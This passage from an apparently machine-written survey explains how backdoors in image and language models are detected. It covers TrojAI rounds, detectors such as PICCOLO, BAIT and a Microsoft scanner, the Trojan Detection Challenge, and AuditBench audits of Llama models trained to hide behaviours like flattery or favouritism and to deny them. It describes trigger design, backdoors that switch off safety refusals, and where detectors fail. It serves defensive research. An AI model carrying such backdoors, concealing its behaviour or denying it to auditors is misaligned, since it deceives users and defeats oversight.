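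Results also vary by chance from run to run. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on one network, at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. A gap between two triggers based on one run each could therefore disappear if the runs were repeated. Averages over many runs, such as the 1% result for NAD and PDB, are more reliable.

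### Three detectors and ten models

Most of these experiments measure removal, but Abad and colleagues also tested whether three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, could identify ten models they had poisoned. The detectors found working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different architectures but missed Narcissus. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. UNICORN could not process greyscale images without modification, so it has no results on MNIST.

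Ten models are too few for precise comparisons. A detector that finds half of all such backdoors would flag two to eight of the ten in about 98% of tests. Abad and colleagues also mention no clean models in this experiment. A detector that called every model backdoored would have had a perfect score, and without clean models, one cannot calculate an AUROC to compare with those from TrojAI or the 2022 challenge. Four of the researchers also designed BAN, so the test is not fully independent.

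The detectors missed Narcissus even though its backdoor worked on most triggered images in the convolutional networks, which is still a warning for anyone who relies on them. But they can detect triggers other than patches. They found AdvDoor, whose trigger is an optimised perturbation, as well as BadNets, which uses a stamped square.

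## Fixed triggers and hidden behaviour in language models

The practice of testing on patches carried over to text, where the closest equivalent is a fixed word or phrase inserted into the input. TrojAI and the main competitions on language-model backdoors all used such triggers. Detectors found backdoored text models about as reliably as backdoored image classifiers. In one round detectors scored perfectly, but the malicious output in that round was also a fixed string. Newer audits test for hidden behaviour that depends on a topic or situation, or that needs no trigger, and their success rates vary much more.

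### Words and phrases as triggers

TrojAI's text rounds ran from 2021 to 2023. Their models classified reviews as positive or negative, identified names in a text or found the answer to a question in a passage. Reese and colleagues describe two kinds of trigger. Some were meaningless combinations of words, which rarely occur by accident but are likely to be noticed by a reader. Others were common idioms. These attract less attention, but ordinary users might type them without meaning to activate a backdoor.

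The text equivalent of the colour filter would change the whole passage, for example by putting every sentence into an unusual grammatical form. TrojAI's text rounds never included such a trigger, so they did not test whether detectors that search for particular words would miss it.

Searching for a trigger made of words is harder than searching for a patch. Neural Cleanse can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the output moves in the right direction, but there are no intermediate steps between two words. Trying every combination is impractical. BERT, a widely used language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 28 trillion three-token triggers.

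The Purdue team got around this by searching over mixtures of words. Its detector PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which gradient descent can change smoothly. PICCOLO inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words with the highest probabilities are treated as possible trigger words. If the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them, PICCOLO classifies it as backdoored, without trying to recover the whole trigger phrase.

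The team's other text detector, DBS, also searches over mixtures, but gradually pushes them towards a single token. Pushing hard from the start would leave the search stuck on real words that don't activate the backdoor.

The table gives the AUROCs for trigger inversion in the first five text rounds.

| Task and date | Purdue | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 94% | 95% |
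| Sentiment, April 2021 | 94% | 79% |
| Names, May 2021 | 92% | 83% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 92% | 84% |
| Mixed tasks, January 2022 | 92% | 75% |

Purdue's scores are close to its 90% to 92% in the first four image rounds. The team also reports an AUROC of around 90% for PICCOLO on two published attacks with dynamic triggers, so its search for individual words also worked on triggers other than TrojAI's fixed phrases.

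Overall scores like these can hide large differences between triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues first ran three detectors on 140 sentiment models from the January 2022 round. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models. DBS and a detector based on the winning method from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge each detected 69%.

Yan and colleagues then trained their own models with three forms of trigger: a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an unusual grammatical structure. Of all the triggers in these tests, the grammatical structure is the most like a colour filter. The rare word was generally the easiest to detect, as expected if text detectors have the same bias as image detectors that look for small patches.

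But detection depended on more than the form of the trigger. PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors on one of the two datasets, even with ordinary training. Results also depended heavily on how strongly the model had learned the backdoor, and in the most extreme case a detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The experiments covered one architecture and two classification tasks, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the experiments show that a benchmark can vary its trigger phrases (TrojAI's had 197 in that round) and still leave out most of what makes a backdoor hard to find.

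### Models that complete their own triggers

In April 2024, TrojAI ran its first round on large language models, which generate text instead of choosing a label. Each backdoor linked a fixed trigger to a fixed response, which made the backdoors very easy to detect for a reason that doesn't apply to image classifiers.

One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When Reese and colleagues gave a backdoored model the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". This phrase appeared many times in the backdoor training data but rarely in the model's original training text, so every token after the first had become extremely likely. The model often completed the malicious response in the same way once it had produced the first token. A language model learns to predict the next token, so training it on a repeated phrase also teaches it to recite the phrase.

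Purdue's detector BAIT searches for the attacker's response and ignores the trigger. It takes a set of ordinary prompts, adds one candidate token after each and lets the model continue. If the candidate is the first token of the attacker's response, the model should continue the same way with high probability, whatever the prompt. The team proved that, under certain assumptions about how the attacker trained the model, these probabilities stay above a fixed bound. BAIT repeats the test for every token in the vocabulary, keeps several possible continuations at each step in case its estimates are slightly off, and flags the model if it finds a sequence with a high enough probability.

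BAIT and an entry from SRI both had an AUROC of 100% in the April round, but the test set had only 12 models. If half of them were backdoored, guessing would produce a perfect ranking about once in 924 attempts, so guessing is an unlikely explanation. However, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% could quite easily get a perfect score on so few models. The Purdue team's larger test, on 125 language models, is more informative. BAIT's average AUROC was 98%, while five older search methods adapted to the task averaged 61%.

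Some of those 125 models had a composite trigger, with one phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. BAIT can handle such triggers because it does not search for triggers. It does assume that the attacker's output is a fixed sequence, as all the responses in the test were.

Another TrojAI experiment suggests how much the fixed format helped. Using 40 models trained for the April round, Reese and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activations that an input had triggered the backdoor. The average AUROC at the best layer was 99.8% when training had placed the response immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere after it. They trained the classifiers on inputs containing the real trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

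*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar method that can work without information about the trigger. In models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such classifiers reportedly detected the misbehaviour before it happened with an AUROC above 99%, even when the examples used to build them contained nothing about the trigger.

TrojAI's test team responded to the thermometer problem by changing what the backdoor did. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it now changed the meaning of the model's response. In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so a method like BAIT had no single string to find. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger inversion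 results includes the April 2024 round but not the October 2024 round that followed, so it doesn't show whether the method still worked after the change.

The trigger stayed fixed, so a detector could still look for a phrase that the model completes too readily, unless the new training also prevented that tendency.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

NIST's admission rules may also have made detection easier. For the April 2024 round, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. An attacker who can try many times, or whose target has many users, might be satisfied with a much lower rate.

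Reese and colleagues tested this with models that NIST had trained but rejected. In the August 2023 question-answering round, backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger to be included. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors still did almost as well on them as on the accepted models, and half of the submissions lost less than five points of AUROC.

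The result was very different for large language models. The four best detectors all scored 100% on the official test set, but when the researchers replaced its backdoored models with weaker ones, the AUROCs varied widely and the worst fell to about chance. This shows that a perfect score in this round depended on strong backdoors. The experiment gives no reliable estimate of how quickly detection declines, because only 12 models met its conditions and "weaker" meant any ASR below 95%.

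### Does detection scale?

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and newer attacks can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. They add that models are growing faster than defences are improving.

That is a strong conclusion from a programme whose detectors had just scored 100%, but the two are compatible. The perfect score came from fixed phrases with fixed responses in models of about 7 billion parameters, and no TrojAI model had more than 9 billion. TrojAI never tested triggers based on concepts or context, so the claim that detectors would fail on them is untested. It is plausible, though, because a search for suspicious words has nothing to find if the trigger is, say, any conversation about a merger.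 "Obsolete" still goes too far for smaller models with fixed strings, which BAIT handled well.

False alarms are another open problem. Reese and colleagues include a study of natural trojans in language models, but the models in that study have planted backdoors. The study measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it processes the text.

One of these models came from a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. *Competition Report* (2024) describes the contest, which was about backdoors that switch off the safety training of LLaMA-7B models. The trigger in the model that Reese and colleagues studied was a fixed string, the name of a plant, at the end of the prompt. The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank but agreed when the trigger was added, and a large share of the attention from its response went to the trigger. Two other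 models each became condescending in response to a single ordinary word, and each gave its own trigger word more attention than a clean model did.

This helps explain how a backdoor works, but the researchers already knew the triggers and used only a few prompts. The study therefore doesn't show whether unusual attention could reveal an unknown trigger, or how often a clean language model would look suspicious.

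### Recovering the attacker's words

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge gave teams the malicious outputs and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and its results. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 outputs, in each of two language models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Every trigger and output was a fixed string. Teams received the triggers for 20 of the outputs as examples. The competition included no clean models, so it measured how well teams could recover triggers, not whether they could recognise a backdoored model.

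The organisers used two scores. The first measured how reliably the submitted triggers produced the required output. The second, recall, measured how similar they were to the real triggers. For an output with real triggers $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ and a set $S$ of submitted triggers, the recall $R$ is

$$R=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\;\max_{s\in S}\;\text{BLEU}(s,t_k)$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recall is the average BLEU score between each real trigger and the submission most similar to it, so a team needs a good match for all ten triggers to get a high recall.

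| Method | Recall | Success at producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, as used by the winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| GCG, standard version | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Random sentences resembling the example triggers | 14–17% | – |

The winning team could produce nearly every malicious output, yet its triggers were no closer to the real ones than random sentences. GCG starts with an arbitrary string, uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, tries some of them and keeps the one that makes the target output most likely. It does not favour the attacker's wording over any other string that produces the same output.

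Many strings other than the real triggers also worked. Maloyan and colleagues found that changing a token or two in a real trigger could often make the output more likely. The organisers trained the final models to respond more specifically to the real triggers, but this helped only slightly. Teams in the 2022 challenge had similar trouble locating patches.

A string that reliably produces the output is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a search might find one for a clean model too. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have inherent weaknesses that make such strings possible. Running the same searches on a clean model would show how much a working string reveals about whether someone planted a backdoor.

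The teams had more help than a real defender would have. They knew the exact outputs, had some of the triggers and could inspect all the weights. One team found strings for unrelated outputs much faster when it started the search from a known trigger. This speedup may be a side effect of planting 1,000 backdoors in one model by the same procedure, in which case the technique would not help against a single backdoor. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the gap between producing outputs and recovering triggers widens as models grow, but does not test this.

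A later competition on models that write code kept the same format and the same two scores. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes models with tens of secret pairs of triggers and malicious code. Teams received the malicious code and had to recover each trigger, which could be at most ten tokens long.

### Fixed strings in newer tests

Defence papers have also kept using fixed strings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests five backdoors that differ in their effects and in how the attacker poisoned the data. At least four have a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. One trigger is a line stating that the current year is 2024, worded the same way every time, so the model doesn't need to work out the date from context. Another consists of four fixed short strings that must appear in the right order, which makes it harder to activate by accident. Fixed strings are convenient for much the same reasons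 as the white square in images.

Some newer detectors work well within these limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples memorised in training, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It systematically exploits the same weakness as the thermometer case.

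The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the method works on models somewhat larger than TrojAI's. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The paper also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

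Benchmarks are becoming more varied. The same paper mentions BackdoorLLM, a framework for comparing attacks and defences across models and settings. *ToxScreen* (2026) varies the model, the type of trigger and the attacker's aim, and tests four methods of recovering triggers. It also withholds a clean version of the model for comparison, because someone who downloads a poisoned model may not have one. Some of its backdoored models scored markedly differently on truthfulness tests after the poisoning, and the models became easier to persuade to break their safety rules. Checking for such side effects substantially reduced the number of false triggers the search reported. A defender could look for these side effects without assuming anything about the trigger, although an attacker might be able to avoid them.

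### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor looks for behaviour that a model's developers would not want, whether or not a particular phrase triggers it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose by training copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours.

None of the behaviours has a fixed string as its trigger. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, so they are not strictly backdoors. Others depend on a topic or situation. One model criticises AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

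The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. The models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker or a stronger method. The 56 models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of teaching and the two methods of preventing confessions.

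The auditor was an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could talk to the model and use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool added. That tool has a second AI system write many varied document openings, has the suspect model continue them as plain text, and shows the results to the auditor.

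Behaviours without a trigger were often the easiest to find. The auditor reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond just by talking to the model, because they showed up in ordinary replies. Behaviours that depended on a topic could also be easy to find. One model withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the auditor found this in 60 of 64 audits, perhaps because the topic is a natural one to ask about. The bias against AI regulation was much harder to find. On one version of the model, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 audits through conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activations in words.

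These results suggest that the difficulty of finding a hidden behaviour depends on how likely the auditor is to come across the situation that triggers it. A fixed phrase of random words is an extreme case, since nobody would type it by chance. Detectors still find such phrases because the model has memorised them.

Memorisation also helped with a trigger based on context. The auditor rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through conversation, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. With a tool that makes the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. The model had in effect generated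 its own trigger, as TrojAI's models did with the thermometer, although this trigger was a fact about the user that could be expressed in many ways.

The training method affected audit success as much as the behaviour did. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two points. The document-completion tool did especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time on those with the weaker training against confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one training method could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

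AuditBench's success rates cannot be compared with the AUROCs from TrojAI. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor knew there was one, so the results don't measure how often it would flag a clean model. The auditor also had to describe the behaviour, which is harder than classifying a model as clean or backdoored, though being allowed ten guesses made this easier. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arose gradually during ordinary training, because brief training on a single behaviour tends to leave clear traces.
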